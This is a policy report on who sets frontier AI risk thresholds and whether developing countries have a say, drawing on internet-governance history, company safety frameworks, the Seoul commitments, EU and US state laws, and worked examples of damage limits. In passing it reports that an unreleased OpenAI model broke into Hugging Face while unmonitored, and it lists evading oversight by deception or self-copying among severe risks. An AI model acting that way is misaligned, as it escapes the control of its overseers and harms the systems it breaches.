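# Who sets AI risk thresholds: representation of developing countries and lessons from internet governance

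## What is an AI risk threshold, and what would it mean to be represented in setting one?

An AI risk threshold is a stated limit on the likelihood and severity of harm from an AI system, above which the risk is unacceptable. The limits that matter most concern frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A small number of companies build these models and write most of the limits themselves. A few governments add legal duties, including some home governments (those of the countries where the developers have their headquarters). A single company can both set a threshold and decide whether its model has crossed it. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *Path to Astra*, is an example. OpenAI wrote the threshold for dangerous hacking ability, evaluated its own model, and concluded that the model had crossed it.

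The consequences can reach every country. A pathogen made with a model's help can spread to Lagos or Dhaka as well as to San Francisco, but people in Lagos and Dhaka had no part in deciding how much of that risk to run. This report is about whether and how developing countries can gain a part in that decision. They have faced a similar problem with the internet. Engineers and companies, mostly in rich countries, settled its technical standards and domain names, and developing countries have been trying to change who decides since the UN summits of 2003 and 2005.

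### From a test result to a safeguard

A safety framework is a developer's published rules for testing its models and responding when they become dangerous. METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), nine of which contained capability thresholds. A capability threshold is a level of ability, such as giving real help with a biological weapon, that triggers extra safeguards or a halt.

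Suppose a company's framework sets a threshold at the point where its model gives meaningful help to a person with basic scientific training who wants to make a known pathogen. Several real frameworks have similar wording. Before release, the company runs an uplift study, which compares people who have the model with people who do not. It recruits 200 volunteers with the right level of training and gives them harmless laboratory tasks that resemble parts of the dangerous work. Half may use only the internet, and the other half may also use the model. Five of the 100 without the model finish the tasks, compared with 20 of the 100 with it.

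The company's staff now have to judge whether a gain of 15 percentage points counts as "meaningful". If they decide it does, the framework requires safeguards. The company might train the model to refuse certain requests, monitor conversations for misuse, check the identity of some users and tighten security against theft of the model. It then tests again with the safeguards in place, and if they fail, it does not release the model. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls rules of this form if-then commitments.

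Nobody in the example has yet measured risk, which combines the probability of a harm with its severity. The uplift study measured neither. To estimate the added risk roughly, let N be the number of people who try to make the pathogen in a year, p₀ each person's chance of success without the model, p₁ the chance with it, and D the number of deaths per successful attempt. The model then adds N × (p₁ − p₀) × D expected deaths a year. Suppose that ten people try each year, that the model raises each one's chance from 1 in 1,000 to 3 in 1,000, and that a successful attempt kills 100,000 people. The model then adds 0.02 successful attempts a year, or one every fifty years on average, and 2,000 expected deaths a year.

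A risk threshold applies to these quantities directly. It might be a rule that no model may add more than one successful attack in 500 years. With ten attempts a year, a model could then raise each person's chance of success by at most 2 in 10,000. The invented model raises it by ten times that much, so its safeguards would have to remove nine tenths of the added risk before release. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, recommend that companies work in roughly this order: set a risk threshold, model how an ability could lead to harm, and find the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the threshold. That level becomes the capability threshold.

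Any such number rests on a judgement about acceptable risk, the risk a decision-maker is willing to let people bear in return for expected benefits. Older industries have put figures on it. Koessler and colleagues cite the American aviation rule that a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million. Between the two figures, operators must make the risk as low as is reasonably practicable.

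AI companies seldom use figures like these. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from the developers' own industry body, describes capability thresholds as the most common type but acknowledges that capabilities are only an indirect proxy for risk. The preference is reasonable because a company can test what its model does, whereas estimating N and D in the calculation above is close to guesswork, and so is inferring an attacker's chance of success from a volunteer's laboratory score. Koessler and colleagues therefore advise companies to rely mainly on capability thresholds until risk estimates improve.

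The proxy's drawback affects some countries more than others, though, because D depends on hospitals, vaccine stocks and how quickly doctors notice an outbreak. In a country where the same pathogen would kill twice as large a share of the population, a model with the same test score poses twice the risk to each person. Koessler and colleagues list society's preparedness among the factors that a model's capabilities leave out, and Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, also criticise capability thresholds for neglecting context outside the model. A country with weak hospitals therefore has a concrete reason to want to help set the limit.

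The terms used in discussing AI risk thresholds are unsettled, which can confuse negotiations over them. OpenAI's 2023 framework used "risk thresholds" for what Koessler and colleagues class as capability thresholds. A post on the OECD's AI policy site, also titled *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, says there is no universally accepted definition. The 'frontier' category is also loosely defined. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), by a largely Chinese group of experts, defines frontier AI by capability alone and includes specialised models and the agents that run on them. The EU's AI Act also uses a compute threshold, putting a general-purpose model in its "systemic risk" class if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Those who set these definitions therefore also decide which models the rules cover.

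Koessler and colleagues argue that regulators are ultimately the most legitimate actors to define risk thresholds. This is easy to accept within one country, but a regulator in Washington or Brussels answers to American or European voters, and the argument does not address people elsewhere who share the risk. Bengio and colleagues observe that acceptable thresholds may vary across regions, and that no established mechanism exists for validating a developer's decision to accept a risk before release. The proposals that Ziosi and colleagues collect include public input through "multistakeholder panels". People in internet governance have used the word "multistakeholder", and argued over it, for two decades.

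### The bodies that run the internet

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes the internet's core protocols, the technical rules computers use to exchange data. It has no formal membership. Anyone may join a working group's mailing list, and people take part as individuals, without a mandate from a country or employer. Working groups decide by "rough consensus", which their chairs judge, sometimes by asking people in the room to hum. Calandro, Gillwald and Zingales stress in *Mapping Multistakeholderism in Internet Governance* that this depends on an appeals process, in which a participant who thinks the chair misjudged the consensus can appeal to an area director and then to two higher boards.

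The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a non-profit in California, coordinates domain names and internet addresses. It decides, for instance, which new endings like .com or .africa come into use and which organisation runs each one. Businesses, engineers, academics and ordinary users can join the groups that draft its policies, and a board of directors makes the final decisions. Governments take part mainly through the Governmental Advisory Committee (GAC), which any national government may join. The GAC advises the board, which can reject its advice.

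The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is the UN agency for telecommunications. Its members allocate radio frequencies, coordinate satellite orbits and agree on technical standards for networks. Nearly every state belongs to it, and each has one vote. Companies and universities may pay to join its technical work, but only states can vote on its treaties.

Five regional internet registries distribute internet addresses, the numbers that identify devices on the network. AFRINIC serves Africa and LACNIC serves Latin America and the Caribbean; the others cover Asia and the Pacific, North America, and Europe with the Middle East. Each registry's members, mostly network operators, pay fees and elect its board. Members and non-members can both join the open discussions that set the rules for handing out addresses.

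The ITU is an example of multilateral governance, in which governments make the rules, usually with one vote per state. On paper, this gives Malawi the same weight as the United States, but citizens and engineers have a say only through their governments. In multistakeholder governance, companies, engineers, civil society and governments make the rules together, in a mix that differs between ICANN, the registries and the IETF. Calandro and colleagues start from an American official's definition, in which all stakeholders take part, decide by consensus and work in the open. They point out that the definition contains no procedure for reaching a decision, so each organisation keeps some discretion over how much anyone's contribution counts. They also quote the researcher Michael Gurstein, who thought the model had worked well while the internet was small, but wanted it studied carefully before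 anyone applied it to other fields.

Frontier AI thresholds currently fit neither description. A company that sets its own capability threshold may consult outsiders, but it has no duty to share decision-making with them.

### Presence, voice, vote and control

A government can truthfully report that it "took part" in a decision it had no power to affect, so it helps to distinguish four levels of influence. The examples below are invented and concern an international panel revising the pathogen threshold.

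Presence means attending the meeting. For example, a health ministry might send an official who has a seat at the panel's meeting and a copy of the draft, but the panel adopts the text without asking what she thinks.

Voice means being heard and answered. The ministry objects in writing that the draft assumes hospitals can isolate patients within two days, which its own hospitals cannot do. The panel, whose rules require it to reply in public, gives its reasons and leaves the draft unchanged.

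Having a vote means sharing in the decision. A two-thirds majority of thirty governments must approve the threshold, and the ministry's government is one of the thirty. It can do little alone, but it can block the text with ten allies.

Control means that a country sets and enforces its own limit. Under its law, a national regulator tests models against that limit and decides which ones companies may offer to the public there.

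Later sections use these levels to judge every case, from domain names to AI summits, but they are a rough measure. Domestic control does nothing about a pathogen made abroad, so for a harm that crosses borders, a vote on the shared threshold could be worth more than full control of the domestic market. The levels also leave out things that make a vote useful. Calandro and colleagues cite five conditions that the political theorist Robert Dahl set for democratic decisions, including adequate information and control over the agenda. A government that hasn't seen the test results can't cast an informed vote on a pathogen threshold, and one that can't put a subject on the agenda can only respond to other people's proposals.

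Existing bodies can be hard to classify. The panel that advised Bengio and colleagues includes nominees of Brazil, India, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda, and it gave "technical feedback only" on a report that recommends no policy. Its role was more than mere presence, since Bengio and colleagues considered its comments.

 It amounts to a voice on the evidence, with no vote on how much risk to accept.

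"Developing countries" here means low- and middle-income countries, most of which belong to the G77, a group of more than 130 states that often negotiates together at the UN. Their interests in AI differ widely. India has a large software industry and would like to build its own advanced models, while a small island state will probably only ever import them. The two might disagree about whether a strict threshold that delays a release protects them or holds them back. The G77 also includes rich countries such as the United Arab Emirates, which is home to G42, one of the twelve companies on METR's list.

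A seat for a government also does not guarantee its people a say. A ministry may want AI for surveillance that its citizens fear, or may never consult them. Calandro and colleagues found that African civil society groups were often shut out of formal international meetings or could not afford the travel. They wrote that whatever African agenda on internet governance existed had not come out of democratic deliberation. They found exceptions, such as a Kenyan network that debated internet policy in open meetings and online and took its recommendations to regional and global forums.

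## Who sets AI risk thresholds today?

In most cases, the company that builds a model sets the model's risk thresholds and decides whether it has crossed them. OpenAI's chief global affairs officer wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that frontier laboratories "largely set their own rules" (Lehane, 2026). Governments have begun to take over parts of this process. It has five parts: naming the dangerous capability, setting the level that counts as dangerous, running the tests, declaring the level crossed, and deciding whether the rule can change.

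### Inside the companies

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lists the AI capabilities the company treats as dangerous. The 2025 version covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI's ability to improve itself. It no longer covers persuasion, which OpenAI had included in 2023 and now handles through other policies. But a few months later, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. Election commissions in countries such as Ghana or Indonesia might care a great deal which company was right, but neither company had any duty to consult them.

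G42, the Emirati company on METR's list, chose to cover biological threats and offensive hacking in its 2025 framework. Although the company is based outside the West, its external advice on thresholds came from METR, which is American, and SaferAI, a French non-profit.

The people who choose which capability to measure usually also choose the threshold level. OpenAI's highest level for hacking, "Critical", roughly describes a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. The company's staff then run most of the tests. They may invite outside evaluators or government institutes to run others, generally on terms the company has agreed to.

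The companies also decide for themselves whether a threshold has been crossed. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the process. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy gives the decision to the chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer". Google DeepMind relies on internal councils, and G42 relies on a governance board of its own executives.

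These rules can constrain a company's work. In August 2026, OpenAI concluded that its unreleased Astra model might have reached the Critical level for hacking, and it paused work on the model. The technology journalist Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company also paused about two weeks of training and made new monitoring compulsory for its most capable training runs, which adds roughly 20% to their computing needs. But the safeguards depended on OpenAI's own forecasts of what its models could do. An unreleased OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI had not been monitoring it. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated the model's abilities.

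Who does this work is also disputed. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI denies this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Outsiders have few ways to verify either account.

The company can also change the rule. OpenAI announced in August that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, saying that the text, mostly from December 2023, no longer fitted the systems it was building. One of its models was then approaching the framework's highest level. The rewrite may well make the rules stricter. OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that rewards a model for good results. But the rules could also become looser, because the 2025 framework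 lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. A competitor in California or Hangzhou can therefore affect OpenAI's thresholds in a way that the government of Nigeria cannot.

At Anthropic, the board approves changes to the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The Trust elects most of the board, and its trustees may not directly hold company stock. This arrangement partly separates the policy from the company's commercial interests, but it gives governments no role.

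### The Seoul promises

In May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' voluntary *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each promised to publish a safety framework with thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable" unless the company reduced them. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the model's risks below those thresholds.

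The companies also accepted that they should define these thresholds with input from "trusted actors", including their "home governments as appropriate". Under this wording, a home government can at most advise, because the company does not need its consent and judges what is appropriate.

The commitments give home governments other privileges. Companies should consider the results of these governments' evaluations, align thresholds with international agreements the governments are party to, and share with them details too sensitive to publish. Six governments have this standing, since nine of the sixteen companies are American and the others are from Canada, China, France, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. None of the companies is based in Latin America, South Asia or Africa.

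A company may treat Kenya's health ministry as a trusted actor but is not required to. The last commitment asks companies to explain how, "if at all", they involve governments, civil society, academics and the public in assessing risks, so a company that consulted nobody could comply by saying so.

There is a reasonable case for favouring home governments. They can compel a company to act, and some hold classified knowledge about weapons that a test designer needs. Sharing the details of a dangerous test with nearly 200 governments would also create risks. These are good reasons to limit who sees the test, but weaker reasons to limit who has a say in how much risk is acceptable, since governments can discuss that without seeing the test questions. The home government is also not a neutral representative of other countries, because its own country gets the jobs and tax revenue from a release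 while the risk is spread more widely.

The day after the companies' announcement, 27 countries and the EU agreed in the Seoul Ministerial Statement to develop shared risk thresholds for frontier AI, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks concludes AI Seoul*. They planned to draw up proposals with companies, civil society and academics before the next summit, in France. Nine low- and middle-income countries signed: India, Indonesia, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria, the Philippines, Rwanda, Türkiye and Ukraine. China took part in the summit but did not sign, although the Chinese company Zhipu had signed the companies' commitments.

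The signatories did make progress on naming dangerous capabilities. They agreed that a model could pose severe risks if it meaningfully helped non-state actors develop or use chemical or biological weapons, or if it could evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself. Rwanda signed the same list as the United States, whereas it has no comparable role in any company framework.

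Governments did not set the thresholds. The Paris summit's declaration of February 2025 contained none, and the United States and Britain declined to sign it. Companies did more to meet their commitments, and METR counted twelve published frameworks by the end of 2025. As a result, the existing thresholds are the ones companies wrote. In autumn 2026, OpenAI was still proposing that shared thresholds be written.

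### What the laws take over

The European Union has taken over more of the process than any other authority. Its AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out how they can comply. Every company that signs the Code's safety chapter must assess four risks: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. These companies can therefore no longer decide on their own to drop manipulation from the list.

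Companies still largely set the level themselves. A signatory defines its own risk tiers, usually based on what a model can do, and must justify why it considers a risk acceptable. It submits this framework to the EU's AI Office. The European Commission can demand information, evaluate a model itself, require changes and, as a last resort, restrict the model or withdraw it from the EU market. The EU therefore has a good deal of control over what companies sell in Europe, but it mostly uses that control to check the limits companies set for themselves.

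Independent experts drafted the Code with nearly 1,000 participants, including international observers. Observers could attend and perhaps comment, but EU institutions made the final decisions. Developing countries may still benefit if companies keep their European safeguards in place elsewhere. They could also copy the law, but its force depends on the size of the country's market. A company that would hesitate to give up the EU's 450 million consumers might withdraw from a country of ten million whose regulator asked for the same tests.

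Regulators with legal powers also get a document from OpenAI that addresses their requirements, while other governments rely on what the company chooses to publish. OpenAI keeps its Preparedness Framework for internal practices and has written a separate Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* describes as focused on specific regulatory obligations, such as model reporting and incident response.

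In the United States, three states have acted before Congress. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and explain how they define the thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk. The legislature defined "catastrophic risk" using figures discussed in the next section, but each developer sets its own capability thresholds and can revise them if it publishes the change and its reasons. California's emergency services office receives reports of serious incidents, and the state's attorney general can sue developers.

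New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, divides authority in much the same way. The trade publication The Paypers (2026), in *New York RAISE Act*, reports that developers with over $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Illinois has a similar law, SB 315, which the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, describes as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

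An audit can catch a company that breaks its own rules, but it is less useful when those rules are too lax. The same limit applies to SB 813, a California bill that had passed the legislature by September 2026. The bill would let the state designate independent organisations to assess AI risks, but it leaves open who decides how much risk is too much.

Each of the three laws is a matter for the voters of a single American state, and none gives a foreign government a part in setting thresholds. But Lehane hopes states will converge on common safeguards that Congress can later adopt nationally, an approach he calls "reverse federalism". If that happens, rules that began in California, New York and Illinois would govern most of the world's leading developers, and through them the models people use in countries such as the Philippines and Kenya.

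### How Anthropic crossed its research threshold

Anthropic's policy, for example, includes a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The worry is that models that help build their successors could improve faster than people can understand or control them. Anthropic chose both the capability and the level, which is a doubling of the pace of progress. The threshold applies if the company observes or expects such an acceleration.

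Anthropic also did the first assessments. Its February 2026 risk report relied partly on a survey of how its staff used its models. METR (2026) reviewed the part on automated research and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, because the survey was small, its questions were too coarse, and people are known to be poor at estimating how much AI speeds up their work. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that research could accelerate substantially before AI fully automated it.

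In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged a considerable speed-up from AI but put it below a doubling. It was less certain in a private version of the report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, by the commentator Brinsa (2026), says that Anthropic's central estimate was just under two and that the company thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR used figures from the private version to calculate that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

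A small METR team then spent eleven weeks examining the question, with unusual access. They reviewed results for released and unreleased models, along with data on computing power and staffing, and interviewed about fifteen employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times if the analysis includes other companies' models.

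The threshold lies well inside that range. A careful analyst could conclude that Anthropic had or had not crossed it, so the outcome depended heavily on who was entitled to decide. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. The review also judged it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

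Five days later, Anthropic declared the threshold met in an amended filing to the US securities regulator, part of its preparations to sell shares to the public. The company based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, and did not concede that its current models had met the threshold.

METR had a strong voice in this process but no vote. It saw private data and published its disagreement, and Anthropic's declaration followed within a week, although the timing does not prove that METR caused it. METR's public reasoning has large gaps because Anthropic could redact non-public information. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that it could help other developers move faster. METR kept the right to disclose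 that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them.

Withholding the methods behind a dangerous acceleration is defensible, because publishing them could spread it. But a science ministry in Brasília or Nairobi, like the American public, then has to take the conclusion on trust. American investors at least had a legal right to a filing.

### Whom the proposals of autumn 2026 would let decide

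By September 2026 the companies themselves were asking for shared rules. OpenAI said on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that their model was FINRA, the American regulator of brokers and investment firms. FINRA is a private organisation that its member firms fund and a federal agency supervises. Under a similar arrangement, the AI companies would write and enforce the standards together. If the body had a supervisor, it would probably be the US government.

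OpenAI's proposal of 21 September, *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, was more international. It called for a mechanism to make national and international standards compatible, with common measurements and procedures for reporting incidents. One of its headings is "The United States should lead". Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI calls for global US-led coalition on AI safety*, adds that the call came as Washington was cautiously exploring coordination with China, including a possible hotline. Countries outside the leading group could presumably adopt the standards, but governments that join after the measurements are agreed have much less influence than those that help choose them.

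On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, went further in *People must remain in control of the future*, proposing limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve, and a developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. OpenAI suggested measuring progress by perplexity, which measures how unsure a model is when predicting the next piece of text. A perplexity of ten means the model is, on average, as unsure as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options, so a lower score means better predictions.

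A single perplexity score would make it easier for rival laboratories to agree on a limit and check each other. But it would hide choices such as which text to test on, which matters because a model could score much better in English than in Yoruba. Perplexity also does not measure harm, so it is an even more indirect proxy for risk than a test of whether a model can help someone work with a pathogen.

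The proposal leaves most of the authority unassigned. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that it does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a laboratory that broke the rules. Altman and Brockman wrote that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence, but they described no procedure for even one society to decide this, let alone 190. The education researcher Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, dismissed the post as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. His criticism has some merit until laboratories agree on a first threshold, but it would be too harsh if they did.

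Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, offered a clearer division of roles. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued for slowing the improvement of AI so that safety work could keep up, and set out three steps:

- Each frontier company gives outside evaluators continuing access, much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this at once.
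- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law would otherwise prevent it.
- The United States and other democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian governments.

Under this plan, evaluators would have a much better view of the tests, but the companies and their governments would still decide the levels. India and Brazil might count among the "other democratic governments", but Amodei gave no role to countries based on the risk they bear. The sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), defines the international step more narrowly, as the United States pursuing coordination with China while keeping its export controls.

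The sequel also outlines American legislation, with required risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators and "speed limits" on AI that improves itself. Amodei's earlier essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, gave more detail about the state's powers. It proposed that qualified third parties test the largest models for four kinds of risk, and that the government be able to block a release if it found the risk unacceptable. This would transfer authority to a public body, which would make the final judgement. That body would be American, and Amodei acknowledged that he was writing mainly about US policy, though he thought most of his recommendations were relevant elsewhere.

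Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but asked why the industry should be allowed to police itself, especially when the man proposing the rules runs the leading company. Karpf proposed public regulation instead. This would solve only part of the problem for people outside the regulating country, because they could not vote out its government either.

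The table shows who holds authority under each instrument and what role the instrument gives to countries that are home to neither the developer nor the regulator.

| Instrument | Who decides | Whom they consult | Role of other countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | OpenAI's leadership | Internal advisory group; outside testers by agreement | None |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Chief executive and responsible scaling officer; the board for changes | Long-Term Benefit Trust; METR as reviewer | None |
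| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework | Internal councils | Outside experts, at the company's choice | None |
| G42's framework | Internal governance board | METR and SaferAI | None |
| Seoul company commitments (2024) | Each company | Home government "as appropriate"; other "trusted actors" | Voice, if a company offers it |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement (2024) | 27 governments and the EU, jointly | Companies, civil society, academics | Nine developing countries signed; no shared thresholds followed |
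| EU Code of Practice | Companies set risk tiers; the Commission can intervene | Nearly 1,000 participants in drafting | Observers during drafting |
| California, New York and Illinois laws | Companies set thresholds; states enforce | Independent auditors in Illinois from 2028 | None |
| OpenAI's proposals (autumn 2026) | Frontier laboratories and a US-led coalition | "Society", by no stated procedure | Could adopt or join standards |
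| Amodei's proposals (autumn 2026) | Companies and governments in democracies; the US with China | Embedded evaluators | Possible for democracies; unstated for others |

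## Which parts of a threshold are value judgements?

Suppose a rule allows no AI model to add more than one successful pathogen attack in 500 years. Somebody had to decide that pathogens needed a rule, that the rule should count attacks, and that 500 years was long enough. Somebody also had to choose what to compare the model with and how sure to be before acting. Scientific evidence can inform all of these decisions but does not settle them.

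Researchers who studied nuclear power and chemicals faced the same difficulty decades ago. Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues argued in *Acceptable Risk* (1981) that people accept options rather than risks. Each option has risks, costs and benefits, and it can stop being acceptable once a better one appears. On this view, whether a given probability of harm is acceptable depends on what comes with it and what the alternatives are. A country with few alternatives may accept a risk that it would reject if it had more options.

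### Choosing the hazards

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses five criteria to decide which capabilities get a threshold. The harm must be plausible, measurable and severe. It must also be "net new", meaning nobody could have caused it in the same way with the tools of about 2021. Finally, it must be "instantaneous or irremediable", meaning people feel it at once or cannot feasibly repair it.

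Evidence can largely establish whether a harm is plausible and whether a test for it exists, but whether to set a threshold for a harm that has no test is a value judgement. Koessler and colleagues suggest starting with harms that are easy to measure, such as deaths, but warn that discrimination, disinformation and social disruption should not be neglected just because they are harder to count.

Whether a harm is irremediable can also depend on where it happens. If a cyberattack wiped a national land registry, a country with offline backups would restore it within a week, while a country that kept a single copy might spend years in court over who owned which plot.

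OpenAI concluded that persuasion did not fit its criteria. Yet its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet Californian and European rules, covers harmful manipulation. The two documents apply to many of the same models, so the difference comes more from their purposes than from any finding about what the models can do. However, OpenAI calls its work on manipulation exploratory and thinks monitoring after release will do more good than testing beforehand.

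How a regulator groups hazards also matters. Koessler and colleagues describe how American rocket-launch rules once limited the risks from debris, toxic release and blast separately, at 30 in a million each. The regulator later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined, which left the total about the same. An AI company with separate but equal limits for biology, hacking and loss of control could meet all three while its total risk was three times any one limit.

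### The unit and size of harm

A coal mine that replaces half its miners with machines may have fewer deaths per tonne of coal and more deaths per miner. Both figures can be accurate, and the owner and the union will probably prefer different ones. Fischhoff, Stephen Watson and Chris Hope made the general point in *Defining Risk* (1984) that choosing which consequences to count, and how, is a value judgement.

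Legislators and companies have made that choice for AI in several ways. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the state currently defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that, in a single incident, a frontier model will play a material part in killing or seriously injuring more than fifty people, or in destroying or damaging property worth more than $1 billion. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* confirms that California's SB 53 uses the same definition. New York's legislature had first chosen other figures, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

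| Definition | People | Money |
|---|---|---|
| RAISE Act as first passed | 100 or more dead or seriously injured | At least $1 billion in damage |
| SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in property damage or loss |
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | More than 50 dead | $1 billion in property damage or losses |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Thousands dead or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage |

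OpenAI uses two definitions of severe harm, and the damage limit in its Preparedness Framework is hundreds of times higher than the other. OpenAI says it chose the higher limit so that the gravest risks would get attention in proportion to their size.

Each definition also implies a rough exchange rate between people and property. Under the Californian rule, 50 casualties and $1 billion trigger the same duties, which implies $20 million per casualty. New York's first version implied $10 million. The legislature doubled that rate by halving the number of people, though no discovery about AI required the change.

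Experts also find the line hard to draw. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 specialists and initially classed financial losses of $10 billion or more as catastrophic. The researchers raised this threshold to $100 billion after a pilot, partly because some estimates already put the damage from AI above $10 billion. Their "severe" category still ended at $10 billion, so losses between $10 billion and $100 billion had no category.

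### One billion dollars in three economies

A fixed sum of money is a larger share of a small economy than of a large one. For a country with an annual output of Y dollars, a $1 billion loss equals 1 billion/Y of that output. The outputs below are rounded approximations for the mid-2020s.

| Country | Annual output (Y) | $1 billion as a share of Y | Time taken to produce $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
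| United States | $30 trillion | 0.003% | 18 minutes |
| Kenya | $120 billion | 0.8% | 3 days |
| Sierra Leone | $7 billion | 14% | 52 days |

An attack that cost Sierra Leone $700 million, a tenth of its annual output, would fall below the $1 billion damage limit used by California and New York. Losing the same share of output would cost the United States $3 trillion. Relative to output, $1 billion in damage to the United States is equivalent to only about $230,000 in Sierra Leone. The Preparedness Framework's limit is higher still. If "hundreds of billions" starts at $200 billion, the limit exceeds Kenya's entire annual output and is nearly thirty times Sierra Leone's.

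The comparison is rough because the laws count property damage, and a country's property is worth more than its annual output. Revised output figures would also shift the percentages. But the American economy is more than four thousand times the size of Sierra Leone's, so neither correction would change the comparison much.

Under the limits on deaths, by contrast, fifty people killed in Freetown count as much as fifty killed in San Francisco. Since reaching either the limit on deaths or the limit on damage is enough, an attack that kills people can qualify however little property it destroys. This is a strong argument for keeping a limit on deaths, but such a limit helps less with an attack that injures nobody directly, such as one that empties a mobile-money system that millions of people rely on for food and wages.

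Counting every death equally is a moral position, though a widely shared one. Someone who cares about whether a society can recover might prefer to count deaths as a share of the population, since fifty deaths would hit a Pacific island of 10,000 people far harder than India. Damage limits could also use a share of economic output, perhaps alongside a fixed sum. That would protect small economies better, but developers would have to consider losses of a few hundred thousand dollars in the smallest economies, and a threshold that low would catch many ordinary accidents.

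### The tolerated probability

None of the definitions in the table includes a tolerated probability, so a "material" risk might mean one in ten or one in ten thousand. OpenAI promises safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" severe risks, and its separate governance framework describes estimating the probability of some harms, but OpenAI doesn't state in either document what probability would be too high.

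Koessler and colleagues found that regulators elsewhere have set thresholds mainly by looking at the risks people already take, copying another industry's number, or weighing costs against benefits.

The first method treats behaviour as consent. If people drive, they presumably accept the risk of driving, so a regulator can allow a similar risk from something equally useful. Fischhoff's point about options is an objection to this inference. A commuter in Freetown may ride a motorcycle taxi because there is no bus, and it would be wrong to conclude from this that Sierra Leoneans want less protection than Swedes.

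Regulators most often set a threshold by copying an existing one, which probably explains why many of them use the same limit on one person's risk of death, one in a million per year. They agree much less about accidents that kill many people at once. For an accident with 1,000 deaths, a British rule on transporting dangerous substances treats a yearly chance of one in a million as acceptable, while a Swiss rule for fixed installations and tunnels treats one in a billion as unacceptable. The rules cover different activities, but both countries have capable engineers and good records, so evidence alone is unlikely to explain a thousandfold gap.

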